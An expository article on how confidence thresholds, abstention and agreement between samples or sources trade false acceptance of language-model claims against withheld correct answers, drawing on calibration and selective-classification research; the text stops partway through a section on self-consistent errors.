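# Confidence thresholds for accepting model claims: how agreement between independent sources trades false acceptance against abstention

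## Accepting, rejecting and abstaining: the terms and the two errors

Large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, write true and false statements in the same fluent style. Any system that relies on their output, such as a search assistant or a fact-checking tool, needs a rule for which statements to pass on. A common rule is a confidence threshold, where the system scores each statement, passes on those that score high enough and holds back the rest. Some systems also require several models or documents to agree. A stricter rule passes on fewer false statements but also holds back more true ones.

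*A Unified Definition of Hallucination* (Liu, Gangal and colleagues, 2025) discusses a model answer that names Haruki Murakami in response to the question "Who won the Nobel Prize in Literature in 2023?" The winner was Jon Fosse. A system with the Murakami answer can assert it, deny it (tell the user that Murakami did not win) or withhold it and reply "I don't know". Denial would be correct here, but it needs no separate treatment, because denying that Murakami won means asserting that he did not, which is another statement the system can accept or withhold.

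A *claim* is a single statement that is either true or false. The Murakami answer contains two, the second being the correct claim that his novels explore alienation and surrealism. Under the definition that Liu and colleagues propose, an output *hallucinates* when at least one of its claims is false, so the Murakami answer hallucinates even though its second claim is true. They ask anyone using the word to name the reference against which claims are judged. Suppose a model is given a passage that places Sherlock Holmes at 221B Baker Street and is asked where Holmes lives. If it replies that Holmes is fictional and has no real address, the reply is a hallucination relative to the passage, although it is true in the real world. Their scheme also has a third status, "unknown", for claims that the reference does not settle, and these cannot be counted as errors.

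A *source* is anything that gives evidence for or against a claim, such as another model, a second sample from the same model, a document or a database. A *confidence score* is a number that should rise with the claim's chance of being true, though whether it does is an empirical question. The *acceptance threshold* is the score a claim must reach to be accepted, and *abstention* means withholding a claim or an answer. A claim either reaches the threshold or doesn't, but *Know Your Limits* (Wen, Yao and colleagues, 2024), a survey of the subject, also counts half-answers of the "I can't answer, but I suppose" kind as abstention.

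### Four outcomes

Suppose a model has produced 1,000 claims, of which 700 are true and 300 false. A checker passes 90% of the true claims and 20% of the false ones.

| | Accepted | Withheld | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| True claim | 630 (correct acceptance) | 70 (missed answer) | 700 |
| False claim | 60 (false acceptance) | 240 (proper abstention) | 300 |
| Total | 690 | 310 | 1,000 |

The two errors are the 60 false acceptances and the 70 missed answers. *Coverage*, the share of claims that the system accepts, is 690 out of 1,000, or 69%. *Selective risk*, the share of accepted claims that are false, is 60 out of 690, or 8.7%. In general, if a share p of the claims is true and the checker passes a share t of the true claims and f of the false ones:

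coverage = p·t + (1 − p)·f

selective risk = (1 − p)·f / coverage

The 60 false claims the checker accepted are 20% of all false claims, 8.7% of accepted claims and 6% of everything the model produced, so "the error rate" in a report could mean any of the three. Selective risk also depends on the mix of true and false claims the checker receives. Given 300 true claims and 700 false ones, the same checker accepts 270 true and 140 false, for a selective risk of 34%.

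### When withholding is right

Withholding the false claim "Murakami won" is a proper abstention, even though the user doesn't learn that the correct answer is Fosse. Changing the threshold can't correct the claim; that takes a better model or a search. A missed answer is a different failure, in which the system has the correct answer but withholds it.

Wen and colleagues count differently. Their outcome table starts from human labels marking the questions on which a model should abstain. If the labellers consider the Nobel question answerable, every "I don't know" counts as over-abstention, whether the answer the model withheld was right or wrong. This is a fair measure of what the user failed to get but a poor measure of the checker, because it counts an abstention as the checker's error even when the model didn't know the answer.

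Errors are also harder to define when the standard for abstaining is evidence instead of truth, because an answer can be correct even if the system had no evidence for it. *Do More Roles or Larger Models Improve LLM Fact-Checking?* (2026) includes a condition in which the fact-checker gets no evidence and so, on one view, should always abstain. But models often answer correctly from memory, so the study does not treat a verdict in that condition as a clear error.

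Refusing a harmful request is different from abstaining, although the wording may be identical. Son, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *A Unified Mechanistic Analysis of Knowledge- and Safety-Based Refusals*, built 213 sets of matched prompts to separate the two. One template is a question about how to find a certain person's phone number. The model should decline if the person is fictional, because there is nothing to know. It should also decline if the person is real and the number is private, because answering would do harm, and in that case the information it withholds may well be true.

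Son and colleagues then examined how internal activity in six models shifts between answering and refusing. The shifts for safety refusals and knowledge refusals pointed in similar directions, with a cosine similarity of 0.70 to 0.79 at the layer where they matched best (1 would mean identical). A simple classifier trained to detect safety refusals also classified 80 to 86% of the knowledge cases correctly, while one trained on knowledge refusals classified only 58 to 63% of the safety cases correctly. They kept only prompts on which all six models behaved as intended, so these figures describe clear cases. Even so, measuring abstention by counting refusals mixes two behaviours that overlap in the models' internal activity as well as in their output. Higher confidence is a reason to release a withheld fact about the Nobel Prize, but not a private phone number. Wen and colleagues therefore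 set separate thresholds for answerability, confidence and human values, and their system abstains when any score falls below its threshold.

### The risk-coverage curve

The checker's 69% coverage is for one threshold. Suppose a laxer threshold accepts 98% of true claims and 60% of false ones, and a stricter threshold accepts 60% of true claims and 5% of false ones.

| Setting | True accepted | False accepted | Coverage | Selective risk | Missed answers |
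|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accept everything | 700 | 300 | 100% | 30% | 0 |
| Lax | 686 | 180 | 86.6% | 20.8% | 14 |
| Middle | 630 | 60 | 69% | 8.7% | 70 |
| Strict | 420 | 15 | 43.5% | 3.4% | 280 |

These rows are points on the *risk-coverage curve*, which plots coverage on the horizontal axis and selective risk on the vertical. At the right-hand end, coverage is full and risk is 30%. Risk falls toward the left, but each step withholds more true claims for every false one. The step to the lax setting withholds 120 false claims and 14 true ones. Going from lax to middle withholds another 120 false claims and 56 true ones. Going from middle to strict withholds only 45 more false claims, along with 210 true ones. Whether that last step is worth taking depends on how much worse a false acceptance is than a missed answer.

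If 30% of the claims are false, an uninformative score gives a flat risk-coverage curve at 30%, because withholding claims at random doesn't change the proportion that are false. A perfect score keeps risk at zero up to 70% coverage, where the true claims run out, and risk then climbs to 30% at full coverage. Real scores fall between these extremes, and their curves may turn upwards at the far left if some of the highest-scoring claims are false.

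*When Should a Language Model Trust Itself?* (2026) compares ways of scoring a model's own answers and shows how much the choice of score matters. One test used Qwen-7B, a small open model, on ARC-Challenge, a set of multiple-choice science questions. With a score based on the answer's average log-likelihood, the model could answer only 0.9% of the questions while keeping errors to 10%. When the score came from the model checking its own answer, coverage at the same error rate rose to 46.3%. The gap was smaller at 80% coverage, where self-checking reduced the error rate from 36.9% to 27.1%. On TruthfulQA, a benchmark of questions that invite popular misconceptions, self-checking helped far less and did worse than another likelihood-based score. A curve of error against coverage therefore describes a particular model, using a particular score, on a particular set of questions.

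Most published comparisons give a single number instead of a curve, which is easily misleading for a system that may abstain. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Strong yet Controllable LLM Abstention without Learning to Abstain*, imagine one model that answers 5% of questions and gets 99% of those right, and another that answers 80% and gets 90% right. The second has higher accuracy over all questions, 72% to 4.95%, but the first has a lower hallucination rate (wrong answers as a share of all questions), 0.05% to 8%. Accuracy treats abstentions as wrong answers, while the hallucination rate treats them as right ones. Neither metric shows which model is better at choosing when to abstain, since the second might also reach 99% if it answered only its most confident 5%.

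The hallucination rate is also easy to improve without any skill at telling true claims from false ones. Withholding 310 of the 1,000 claims at random reduces the number of false claims accepted from 300 to about 207, but selective risk stays at 30%.

Zhang and colleagues address this by comparing systems at the same coverage. Results for two OpenAI models from 2025 show what this adds. OpenAI's *Introducing SimpleQA* describes a benchmark of short factual questions, with responses graded as correct, incorrect or "not attempted". According to OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate*, o4-mini got 24% of the questions right and 75% wrong and abstained on 1%. The newer gpt-5-thinking-mini got 22% right and 26% wrong and abstained on 52%. The older model had slightly higher accuracy, but its selective risk was about 76%, compared with about 54% for the newer one.

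The newer model answered only 48 questions in every 100, with a risk of 54%. If o4-mini had withheld answers at random until it also gave only 48, its risk would have stayed at 76%. If it had instead used a confidence score that ranked every right answer above every wrong one, it would have kept all 24 of its right answers and added 24 wrong ones to reach 48, for a risk of 50%. The newer model's risk is close to that minimum, so it chose well which questions to leave unanswered. Its risk is still very high, since more than half of the answers it gave were false.

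High selective accuracy can also make a system look better than it is. Yang (2026), in *Calibrated Selective Fact-Checking via Evidence Chain Evaluation*, tested a fact-checker with three verdicts (confirmed, refuted, uncertain) on 95 claims. It returned "uncertain" on six and was right on 97.8% of the other 89, making two errors. A simpler system, the same model with web search and no option to abstain, scored 97.9% on all 95 claims, also making two errors. Abstaining on six claims therefore left the fact-checker with as many errors as the simpler system. Yang reports that the search system was stronger overall, but both made so few errors that a benchmark of 95 claims can hardly rank them.

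### Where the reject option comes from

The idea is much older than language models. In the 1950s, C. K. Chow of the Burroughs Corporation was working on machines that read characters from business documents such as cheques, where smudged print made some characters ambiguous. Chow's *An Optimum Character Recognition System Using Decision Functions* (1957) lets the machine reject a character instead of identifying it. Chow assigned a penalty to every outcome, highest for an undetected error, lower for a rejection and lowest for a correct reading, and derived the rule with the lowest expected penalty.

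In a second paper, from 1970, Chow noted that the machine would have correctly read some of the characters it sends to manual inspection, so the exchange of errors for rejections is "seldom one for one". Chow also proved that under the best rule, further rejections prevent fewer and fewer errors, as in the step from the middle setting to the strict one.

Chow assumed that the designer knows all the relevant probabilities. El-Yaniv and Wiener (2010), in *On the Foundations of Noise-free Selective Classification*, asked what a learner can guarantee from a finite set of labelled examples, and made coverage, risk and the risk-coverage trade-off central terms of the problem. One of their strategies keeps every candidate rule that fits the training examples and accepts a new case only if all of those rules classify it the same way. If one of the candidate rules is exactly right, the strategy never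 errs on the cases it accepts. With a finite set of candidates, the share of cases it rejects shrinks in proportion to one over the number of training examples, but with infinitely many candidates it may have to reject everything. When a panel of language models votes on a claim, there is no guarantee that any of them is right, so they may all agree on a wrong answer.

Researchers later applied the framework to neural networks and, from about 2020, to question answering, a line of work that *Capability Self-Assessment in Large Language Models* (2026) traces back to Chow. This changed the problem in two ways. Chow's machine chose from a short fixed list of characters, but a language model composes its answer freely, so someone must first decide what the claims are. Chow also assigned a fixed penalty to each kind of rejection, but if a withheld claim goes to a human reviewer, the penalty depends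 on how often the reviewer gets it right. *Do More Roles or Larger Models Improve LLM Fact-Checking?* therefore treats the fixed penalty as the special case in which the reviewer's expected loss is the same for every claim.

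## Where the acceptance threshold comes from

Choosing between the checker's middle and strict settings requires assigning a number to how bad each kind of error is. The right threshold can then be calculated from those numbers.

### From costs to a threshold

Suppose a correct answer earns 1 point, an abstention earns nothing and an error loses L points. An answer with probability p of being right then has an expected score of

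p − (1 − p)·L

This is positive exactly when p is greater than the threshold t = L/(1 + L). Solving for the penalty gives L = t/(1 − t).

| Threshold t | Penalty L | Expected score if 60% likely to be right | If 80% likely | If 95% likely |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.2 | 0.6 | 0.9 |
| 0.75 | 3 | −0.6 | 0.2 | 0.8 |
| 0.9 | 9 | −3.0 | −1.0 | 0.5 |

An answer that is 80% likely to be right is worth giving if the penalty for an error is 1 or 3 points, but not if an error cancels out nine correct answers.

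The same calculation can be used to choose between the checker's settings. At a penalty of 3, the middle setting scores 630 − 3 × 60 = 450 points and the strict one 420 − 3 × 15 = 375. At a penalty of 9, the scores are 90 and 285, so the strict setting is better. The two tie at a penalty of about 4.7, which corresponds to a threshold of 82%. Of the 255 claims that the middle setting accepts and the strict one withholds, 210 are true, which is also 82%, so a user with a higher threshold is better off without those claims.

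A threshold of 75% admits claims with up to a 25% chance of being false, but selective risk is usually much lower than 25% because most accepted claims have probabilities well above the threshold. The derivation assumes that p is a real probability. If claims with a confidence score of 0.9 are true only 70% of the time, a system with a threshold of 0.75 will accept them even though they lose points on average.

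Chow reached the same result with costs in place of points. Suppose a correct reading costs nothing, an error costs E and a rejection costs R. Accepting a reading that has probability p of being correct then costs (1 − p)·E on average, so the machine should accept when p is at least 1 − R/E. If a human check costs £2 and a published falsehood costs £20, the threshold is 90%. Only the ratio of the two costs matters, so doubling both leaves the threshold at 90%.

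### Accepting, rejecting or neither

A fact-checker can also declare a claim false, as Yang's system does with its "refuted" verdict. Suppose a correct denial earns 1 point and denying a true claim loses M points. If p is the probability that the claim is true, denial has an expected score of (1 − p) − p·M, which is positive when p is below 1/(1 + M). The system therefore accepts a claim when p is above L/(1 + L), where L is the penalty for accepting a false claim, rejects it when p is below 1/(1 + M), and abstains in between. With both penalties at 3, it accepts above 75% and rejects below 25%. Raising L to 9 moves the acceptance threshold to 90% and leaves the rejection threshold at 25%.

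The lower cut-off is the ordinary threshold applied to the claim's negation, which has an 80% chance of being true when the claim has a 20% chance. The middle band exists only if the penalties for errors are large enough that L times M is greater than 1. If both penalties are 0.5, at least one verdict always has a positive expected score, so the system should never abstain.

For open questions, a correct denial is often worth less than a correct confirmation. Telling a user that Murakami did not win the Nobel Prize doesn't tell them who did. If a correct denial earns only 0.2 points and a wrong one still loses 3, the lower cut-off drops from 25% to about 6%. Claims between the two cut-offs are worth sending to a search engine, a second model or a human reviewer, whose evidence may move them past either cut-off.

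### Why models guess

Most tests of language models have an error penalty of zero, which makes the threshold zero too. *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, a September 2025 paper by researchers at OpenAI and Georgia Tech, uses this fact to explain hallucination. As an example, the researchers asked DeepSeek-V3 for the birthday of co-author Adam Kalai and told it to respond only if it knew. It gave three different wrong dates in three attempts.

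Part of the explanation concerns pretraining, the stage in which a model learns to predict text. Birthdays follow no pattern, so a model can't infer one it has not seen. If 20% of the birthday facts in the training data appear only once, the theory predicts that a freshly pretrained model will get at least 20% of birthdays wrong. Later training could teach the model to say "I don't know" in these cases, and the rest of the argument explains why it often fails to. It has three premises:

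1. Common tests give no credit for abstaining. Of ten popular benchmarks in the paper, nine mark each answer right or wrong and give nothing for "I don't know". In the tenth, WildBench, a language model grades responses on a ten-point scale, and its rubric may rank an admission of ignorance below a fair answer with false details.
2. Under such marking, guessing beats abstaining. A random guess at a birthday has a 1 in 365 chance of earning a point, and a blank has none. Giving the model a search engine doesn't change this, because guessing still pays whenever the search fails.
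3. Developers optimise models for these tests. They choose data, designs and training methods partly by benchmark scores, so they favour whatever produces guesses.

The paper compares two hypothetical models that are identical except that, when unsure, one always says so and the other guesses. The guessing model would score higher on nearly every benchmark. According to the paper, adding a few tests for hallucination would not help much, because the many tests that reward guessing would outweigh them.

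### Stating the target in the prompt

As a remedy, the 2025 paper proposes attaching a *confidence target*, t, to each question. The prompt tells the model to answer only if it is more than t confident, and states that a mistake loses t/(1 − t) points, a correct answer earns 1 and "I don't know" earns 0. (The paper lists a penalty of 2 for t = 0.75, but its own formula gives 3.) Some human exams have long worked this way, including India's JEE and earlier versions of the American SAT. The paper calls for adding targets to the major existing benchmarks, such as the software-repair test SWE-bench.

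Error penalties are an old idea, but telling the model about them is new. If the model isn't told the penalty, a cautious model scores best when the penalty is high and a bold one when it is low, so no imperfect model is best overall. If the prompt states the confidence target t, the best policy at every setting is to answer when the chance of being right exceeds t and otherwise abstain. The paper calls this *behavioural calibration*. It doesn't require the model to report a confidence figure. An auditor can test for it by asking the same questions under several targets and comparing the rates of correct and wrong answers.

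The same four researchers tested the idea on four leading models of late 2025 in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026). With their safeguard, a model answered each of SimpleQA's 4,326 questions twice and abstained if it judged the two answers inconsistent. Under ordinary accuracy scoring, the safeguard lowered GPT-5's score from 0.49 to 0.42 and Grok 4's from 0.49 to 0.36. When the prompt stated a penalty of 1, the safeguard raised GPT-5's score from 0.18 to 0.30 and Grok 4's from 0.22 to 0.26.

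The safeguard also raised GPT-5's score from 0.05 to 0.28 under a penalty of 1 that the prompt did not mention, so the penalty alone is enough to reward caution. Stating the penalty helped even without the safeguard, raising GPT-5's score from 0.05 to 0.18. The safeguard also improved the score under a stated penalty of zero, but that comparison is weaker evidence because the researchers had the model pick the better of its two answers instead of abstaining.

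### Whose costs, and which questions

A benchmark can use any target to test whether a model can follow it, but someone has to choose the target for a deployed system. OpenAI's paper describes a penalty matched to real harm as impractical, because the harm varies with the problem, the application and the users, and it accepts targets that are somewhat arbitrary or even random. Kalai and colleagues acknowledge that users rarely state a threshold. OpenAI's published rules for its models rank a correct answer above no answer and no answer above a wrong one, but they don't specify by how much.

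Suppose two users each gain 1 point from a correct answer and nothing from a withheld one, but an error loses the first user 1 point and the second user 9. A system uses a compromise threshold of 75% for both. It gives them an answer that is 80% likely to be right, which loses the second user 1 point on average. It withholds an answer that is 60% likely to be right, which would have gained the first user 0.2 points on average. No single threshold suits both users, but the system can avoid the compromise by reporting a probability with each claim and letting each user set the threshold, provided the probabilities are well calibrated.

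A hard question doesn't need a different threshold just because it is hard, since difficulty lowers p and the rule already takes p into account. The threshold should change when wrong answers differ in how much harm they do, which can happen even within one question. Kalai and colleagues note that overestimating a lift's capacity is more dangerous than making a small slip when helping a student. A single penalty for wrong answers can't capture such differences, and they say that their scheme deliberately keeps to three outcomes.

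The third premise, that scoring shapes training, has the least direct support. OpenAI writes in its summary of the research that evaluations "do not directly cause hallucinations"; they create incentives to which developers respond. In *Honesty over Accuracy*, Mohamadi, Wang and Li (2025) trained a small model on logic puzzles with different error penalties in its training reward. Higher penalties produced fewer errors and greater accuracy on the puzzles it answered. So changing the reward changes how often a model abstains, but the experiment can't show whether changing a leaderboard would change the rewards that companies use. OpenAI released gpt-5-thinking-mini despite its slightly lower accuracy on SimpleQA, so a developer will sometimes accept a lower score without any change to the test.

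### Whether models obey a stated threshold

A confidence target is useful only if models can act on it. Kumaran, Daw and colleagues at Google DeepMind ran the most detailed test of this in *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026). They turned 1,000 SimpleQA questions into multiple choice with four options and gave them to four models in up to four phases.

In phase one, the models had to answer. The researchers recorded the probability each model assigned to its chosen option, rescaled using a separate set of 1,000 questions to match the model's accuracy. In phase two, they added abstaining as a fifth option. GPT-4o went from 63.7% right and 36.3% wrong to 30.0% right, 13.4% wrong and 56.6% abstentions. It gave up about 34 right answers per 100 questions to avoid 23 wrong ones, which improves its score only if a wrong answer loses more than about 1.5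 points for every point a right answer earns.

Low confidence in phase one predicted abstention in phase two far better than the question's difficulty or subject did. The researchers used this relationship to estimate each model's natural threshold, the confidence at which it abstains half the time. It was about 77% for GPT-4o, 74% for DeepSeek and 39% for Gemma 3 27B. These thresholds may partly reflect the prompt, which warned the models that some questions might have no correct option (all had one) and that it was better to be safe than sorry. *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness* (2026) compared a prompt containing such a warning with a neutral one and found that abstention rates varied with both the wording and the model. With either prompt, models abstained more often on questions they had got wrong when forced to answer.

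Phase three tested whether Gemma's confidence affects how often it abstains. The researchers took the difference between the model's internal activity on high-confidence and low-confidence questions, then added or subtracted it while the model worked on 500 other questions. Gemma abstained on as many as 66.5% of these questions when they pushed confidence down, and as few as 7.0% when they pushed it up. This shows that the internal signal controls abstention, but the signal may partly encode a readiness to abstain as well as confidence, because the team had sorted the questions by the gap between the model's confidence in its best answer and its probability of abstaining.

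In phase four, the prompt stated a threshold, from 0 to 100% in steps of ten. The model had to rate its confidence silently, answer if the rating was above the threshold and otherwise abstain. A model that is 80% confident should therefore switch from answering to abstaining when the threshold passes 80%. All the models abstained more as the threshold rose, but few followed it closely.

| Model | Natural threshold | Stated threshold at which it abstains half the time when 80% confident | Threshold points offset by one extra point of confidence |
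|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 77% | 46% | 1.80 |
| DeepSeek | 74% | 76% | 1.05 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 39% | 54% | 0.66 |

GPT-4o and Gemma were both too cautious at this level of confidence. DeepSeek looks almost perfect on average, but according to the fitted curve, when it is 80% confident it still abstains about 13% of the time under a threshold of zero and only about 65% of the time under a threshold of 100%. For GPT-4o, raising the stated threshold by ten points improved accuracy on the answered questions by only about one point. With the original prompt, Gemma abstained on fewer than 5% of questions until the threshold reached 80%. The team had another model write 20 paraphrases and used the one that worked best, so Gemma's row in the table gives the results for that paraphrase.

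Models respond even less when the prompt states a penalty and leaves them to work out the threshold. *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?* (Wang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) tested ten models, including GPT-5-mini and Gemini 3 Flash, with stated penalties of up to 100 points for a wrong answer. At 100 points, a model should answer only when it is at least 99% confident, yet the models still answered almost everything on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard questions. Telling them to use their confidence when deciding whether to answer made almost no difference. *Honesty over Accuracy* reports that under severe penalties, leading models typically abstained less than 1% of the time while getting more than 10% of questions wrong.

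Kalai and colleagues had more success when the prompt offered credit for abstaining, which is mathematically equivalent to penalising errors. All four models abstained more as the credit rose. But at credits equivalent to penalties of 3 and 9, every model scored below zero without the safeguard, so each would have done better by never answering.

The prompting method in *I-CALM* (Zong, Li and colleagues, April 2026) also centers on credit for abstaining. The researchers ask the model for a confidence figure, tell it that a correct answer scores +1, a wrong one −1 and "I don't know" +0.4, and add five principles such as "Do not make assumptions without evidence". If p is the probability that an answer is correct, answering has a higher expected score than abstaining when p − (1 − p) exceeds 0.4, so the implied threshold is 70%. Whenever the model abstains, the researchers then make it give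 its best guess, to see whether the answer it withheld was correct.

On PopQA, a set of factual questions, many about obscure subjects, GPT-5 mini normally answered 97% of the questions and got 53% of those wrong. With I-CALM, it answered 56% and got 36% of those wrong, withholding 64% of its wrong answers and keeping 81% of its right ones. When it was simply allowed to say "I don't know", it answered only 29% of the questions and kept fewer than half of its right answers. But under the announced payoffs, GPT-5 mini with I-CALM earned about 0.34 points per question, less than the 0.4 it would have earned by always abstaining. The other two models in the main comparison, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite and Llama 3 8B, also earned less than 0.4.

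More extreme payoffs show how loosely the models follow the arithmetic. When Zong and colleagues raised the penalty for an error from 1 to 100, the threshold should have risen to 99%, but GPT-5 mini withheld about the same share of its wrong answers as before. When they raised the reward for abstaining to 40, no answer was worth giving, yet the model still gave 68% of the answers it had right. But errors did fall, from 42% to 29% of the answers it gave. The reward for abstaining seems to encourage caution in general more than it enters into a calculation of which answers to give.

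The alternative is to ask the model for an answer and a confidence figure, and let ordinary code apply the threshold. Zong and colleagues compared this with I-CALM at equal coverage and report that I-CALM was 28.7% better on average at separating right answers from wrong ones. That average combines gains of 78% for Llama, the weakest model, and 16% for Gemini with a loss of 8% for GPT-5 mini. Plain thresholding therefore worked better for GPT-5 mini, the model that reported its confidence most usefully.

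Wang and colleagues also applied the threshold outside the models, using the confidence each model stated. On Humanity's Last Exam, with penalties of 10 or more, this improved all ten models' results. GPT-5-mini's score, adjusted for the size of the penalty, rose from −0.54 to −0.09. But all ten stayed below zero, the score for answering nothing, because their stated confidence was far too high. GPT-4.1-mini stated an average confidence of 91% on questions it nearly always got wrong. When confidence figures are this inflated, code that applies the right threshold exactly can still accept false claims.

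## Confidence from a single model, and what repeated answers show

Calibration and ranking are separate properties of a confidence score, and an acceptance threshold can depend on either. A score can be far too high and still be useful, as long as true claims score higher than false ones. Even if scores are right on average, they may not help a system choose which claims to accept.

### Calibration and ranking

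Suppose a model makes ten claims, of which seven are true. One scoring method gives every claim 70% confidence. Another gives the true claims 99% and the false ones 95%.

| | Flat score | Inflated score |
|---|---|---|
| True claims | 70% | 99% |
| False claims | 70% | 95% |
| Expected calibration error | 0 | 0.29 |
| AUROC | 0.5 | 1 |
| Accepted at a threshold of 75% | none | all ten |
| Points earned with a penalty of 3 | 0 | −2 |

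The flat score is perfectly calibrated, because 70% of the claims given 70% are true, but every claim has the same score, so no threshold can separate them. The inflated score ranks every true claim above every false one, and a threshold of 97% would accept only the seven true claims. But the threshold for a penalty of 3 is 75%, and every claim passes that threshold under the inflated score. Accepting them all earns fewer points than accepting none, which is the result with the flat score.

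*Expected calibration error* (ECE) measures miscalibration. Claims are grouped into bins by score, and each bin's gap is the difference between its average score and the share of its claims that are true. ECE is the average of these gaps, weighted by the number of claims in each bin. The inflated score has a gap of 1 point on seven claims and 95 points on three, so its ECE is 0.7 × 0.01 + 0.3 × 0.95 = 0.29. The result depends somewhat on the choice of bins, and a single bin from 90 to 100% would give 0.28.

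*AUROC* (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) is the chance that a randomly chosen true claim scores higher than a randomly chosen false one, with ties counting as half. A score that ranks claims no better than a coin toss has an AUROC of 0.5. *Equal Difficulty, Unequal Confidence* (2026) points out that rescaling a score without reordering the claims leaves AUROC unchanged. Recalibration can therefore lower the inflated score's values, but it can't make the flat score useful.

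A threshold calculated from how bad false acceptance is relative to abstention needs calibrated scores. If someone picks the threshold by trying out cut-offs on labelled claims, the scores can be inflated, because only their ranking matters. ECE and AUROC both summarise the whole range of scores, but a strict threshold depends on the claims near the top. A scoring method with a high AUROC may still give some false claims its highest scores, and no threshold will then remove them without withholding nearly everything.

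In an experiment from August 2026, a strong model's confidence was poorly calibrated but still of some use for ranking problems. Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues (2026), in *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?*, had ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Ultra choose 100 open conjectures in geometric analysis that it estimated it had at least a 50% chance of settling, and state a probability for each. They then dropped 13 that were already solved or badly posed. On the other 87, the model's average forecast was 61.7%, and it settled nine, or 10.3%. The ECE was 0.51. The AUROC was 0.71, though this figure is rough because there were only nine successes. The model settled 4 of the 17 conjectures it had rated at 75% or higher and 5 of the remaining 70.

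Calibration is better on ordinary questions, but it varies between models. *ConfidenceBench* (2026) reports an ECE of about 0.07 for GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.6 and 0.34 for Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite. In *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* (2026), GPT-5.6-sol stated about 98% confidence on average but was right about 82% of the time. It gave almost all its answers with 90 to 100% confidence, so any threshold up to 90% would have accepted nearly all of them.

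Even a score that ranks answers very well by correctness only identifies which ones to withhold. In *Consistency Is Not Correction*, Sethi (2026) tested a checker that reworded the prompt and replaced an answer if too few of the rewordings reproduced it. With a small model, the checker's score reached an AUROC of 0.99. Yet the checker didn't change whether any task succeeded or failed, and it required more than four times as many model calls.

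### Six ways to score an answer

A language model writes one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time and assigns a *token probability* to every candidate for the next one. Multiplying the probabilities of an answer's tokens gives the probability of that exact wording. Long answers have small products, so researchers usually average the logarithms of the probabilities instead. The score depends on wording as well as content. A model may put nearly all its probability on answers that name the same person, but divide it between "Jon Fosse" and "The winner was Jon Fosse".

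*Stated confidence* is a number the model writes when asked how sure it is. To compute the third score, *P(True)*, the system shows the model its own answer, asks whether that answer is true or false, and records the probability of the token "True". Stated confidence works through any chat interface, but P(True) requires access to token probabilities.

A *probe* is a small classifier that uses the model's internal activations to predict whether the model's answer is right. Someone has to train it on answers already labelled right or wrong, and the model's owner has to allow access to the activations. The probe is the only one of the six that uses outside information about which answers were correct.

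The last two scores need several samples. Suppose a model answers the Nobel question ten times, naming Fosse six times in various wordings, Murakami three times and a third writer once. *Self-consistency* is the share of samples that give the most common answer, here 0.6. *Semantic entropy* uses the whole spread of answers. The system groups answers that mean the same thing, usually by testing whether each one implies the other, and calculates

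H = −Σ pᵢ log pᵢ

where pᵢ is the share of samples in group i. The result is 0.90 for this example, 0 if all ten answers agree and 2.30 if all ten differ. If the four other answers had named four different writers, self-consistency would still be 0.6, but semantic entropy would rise to 1.23.

Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, presented the method as a way to detect *confabulations*, which they describe as the subset of hallucinations that are both wrong and arbitrary. A falsehood the model has learned is not arbitrary, so it is not a confabulation.

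Del, Kängsepp and colleagues (2026), in *How Uncertainty Estimation Scales with Sampling in Reasoning Models*, compared stated confidence with self-consistency on 17 tasks. They used three open models that write out long chains of reasoning before answering. These are the average AUROCs:

| Score | Mathematics | Other sciences | Humanities |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stated confidence, one sample | 0.713 | 0.738 | 0.685 |
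| Stated confidence, eight samples | 0.814 | 0.783 | 0.726 |
| Self-consistency, eight samples | 0.794 | 0.755 | 0.713 |
| Average of both scores, two samples | 0.842 | 0.802 | 0.749 |

Combining both scores over two samples worked better than using either score alone over eight, so the scores must carry partly different information. In the humanities, however, the combined score still ranked a wrong answer above a right one in about a quarter of pairs.

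### The argument from repetition

The case for trusting a repeated answer goes roughly like this:

1. A model that knows the answer will give it nearly every time.
2. A model that doesn't know will guess, and its guesses will differ.
3. So an answer that keeps coming back is probably one the model knows.

The second premise fits DeepSeek-V3's three different dates for Adam Kalai's birthday. It fails when the model has learned something false, because all the samples come from that model and can repeat the same wrong answer.

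Suppose a model is asked 1,000 questions, each several times. It answers 600 correctly every time, gives the same wrong answer every time to 200, and gives a different wrong answer each time to the other 200. A single sample is right 60% of the time. Accepting only answers that recur in all ten samples removes the varying errors and leaves 800 answers, of which 200 are wrong, for a selective risk of 25%. A hundred samples would give the same 25%, because the remaining errors are identical in every sample.

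Statistically independent samples can still have this problem. For a given question, each sample is a separate draw from the model's distribution of answers, and further draws only measure that distribution more precisely. If the model gives the right answer 40% of the time and one particular wrong answer 60% of the time, a majority vote of nine samples is right about 27% of the time, and a majority vote of 51 about 7%. *A latent dimension of Condorcet's jury theorem for multiple AI advisers* (2026) makes the same point about questions where the chance of a right answer is below half. Huang (2026) writes in *Training-Free Interventions for Hallucination in Large Language Models*, a review of methods for reducing hallucination, that such agreement "supplies no independent witness".

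High agreement on a false answer requires errors to concentrate on that answer. *When Does Consensus Mean Correctness?* (2026) uses this to set a cut-off for agreement. If no single wrong answer has more than half of the total probability of error, the model can't give any wrong answer more than half the time, so an answer above that cut-off must be right. If the limit is a third, the cut-off is also a third. But in the cases where the models' most common answer was wrong, that answer typically had between two-thirds and three-quarters of the total probability of error. At that concentration, only agreement above two-thirds to three-quarters would rule out a false consensus, and in half the cases the errors were even more concentrated.

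Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Too Consistent to Detect*, tested how well the scores detect repeated errors. They compared each model's standard answer with 15 further samples, and called an error self-consistent if all 16 answers meant the same thing. They then measured how well each score separated right answers from self-consistent errors and from other errors, using four models of 7 to 14 billion parameters and two sets of factual questions.

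| Score | AUROC on errors that vary | AUROC on self-consistent errors |
|---|---|---|
| Token probability | 0.65–0.86 | 0.46–0.63 |
| P(True) | 0.67–0.85 | 0.53–0.75 |
| Semantic entropy | 0.82–0.92 | 0.36–0.54 |
| Probe, trained on the same dataset | 0.86–0.96 | 0.75–0.86 |

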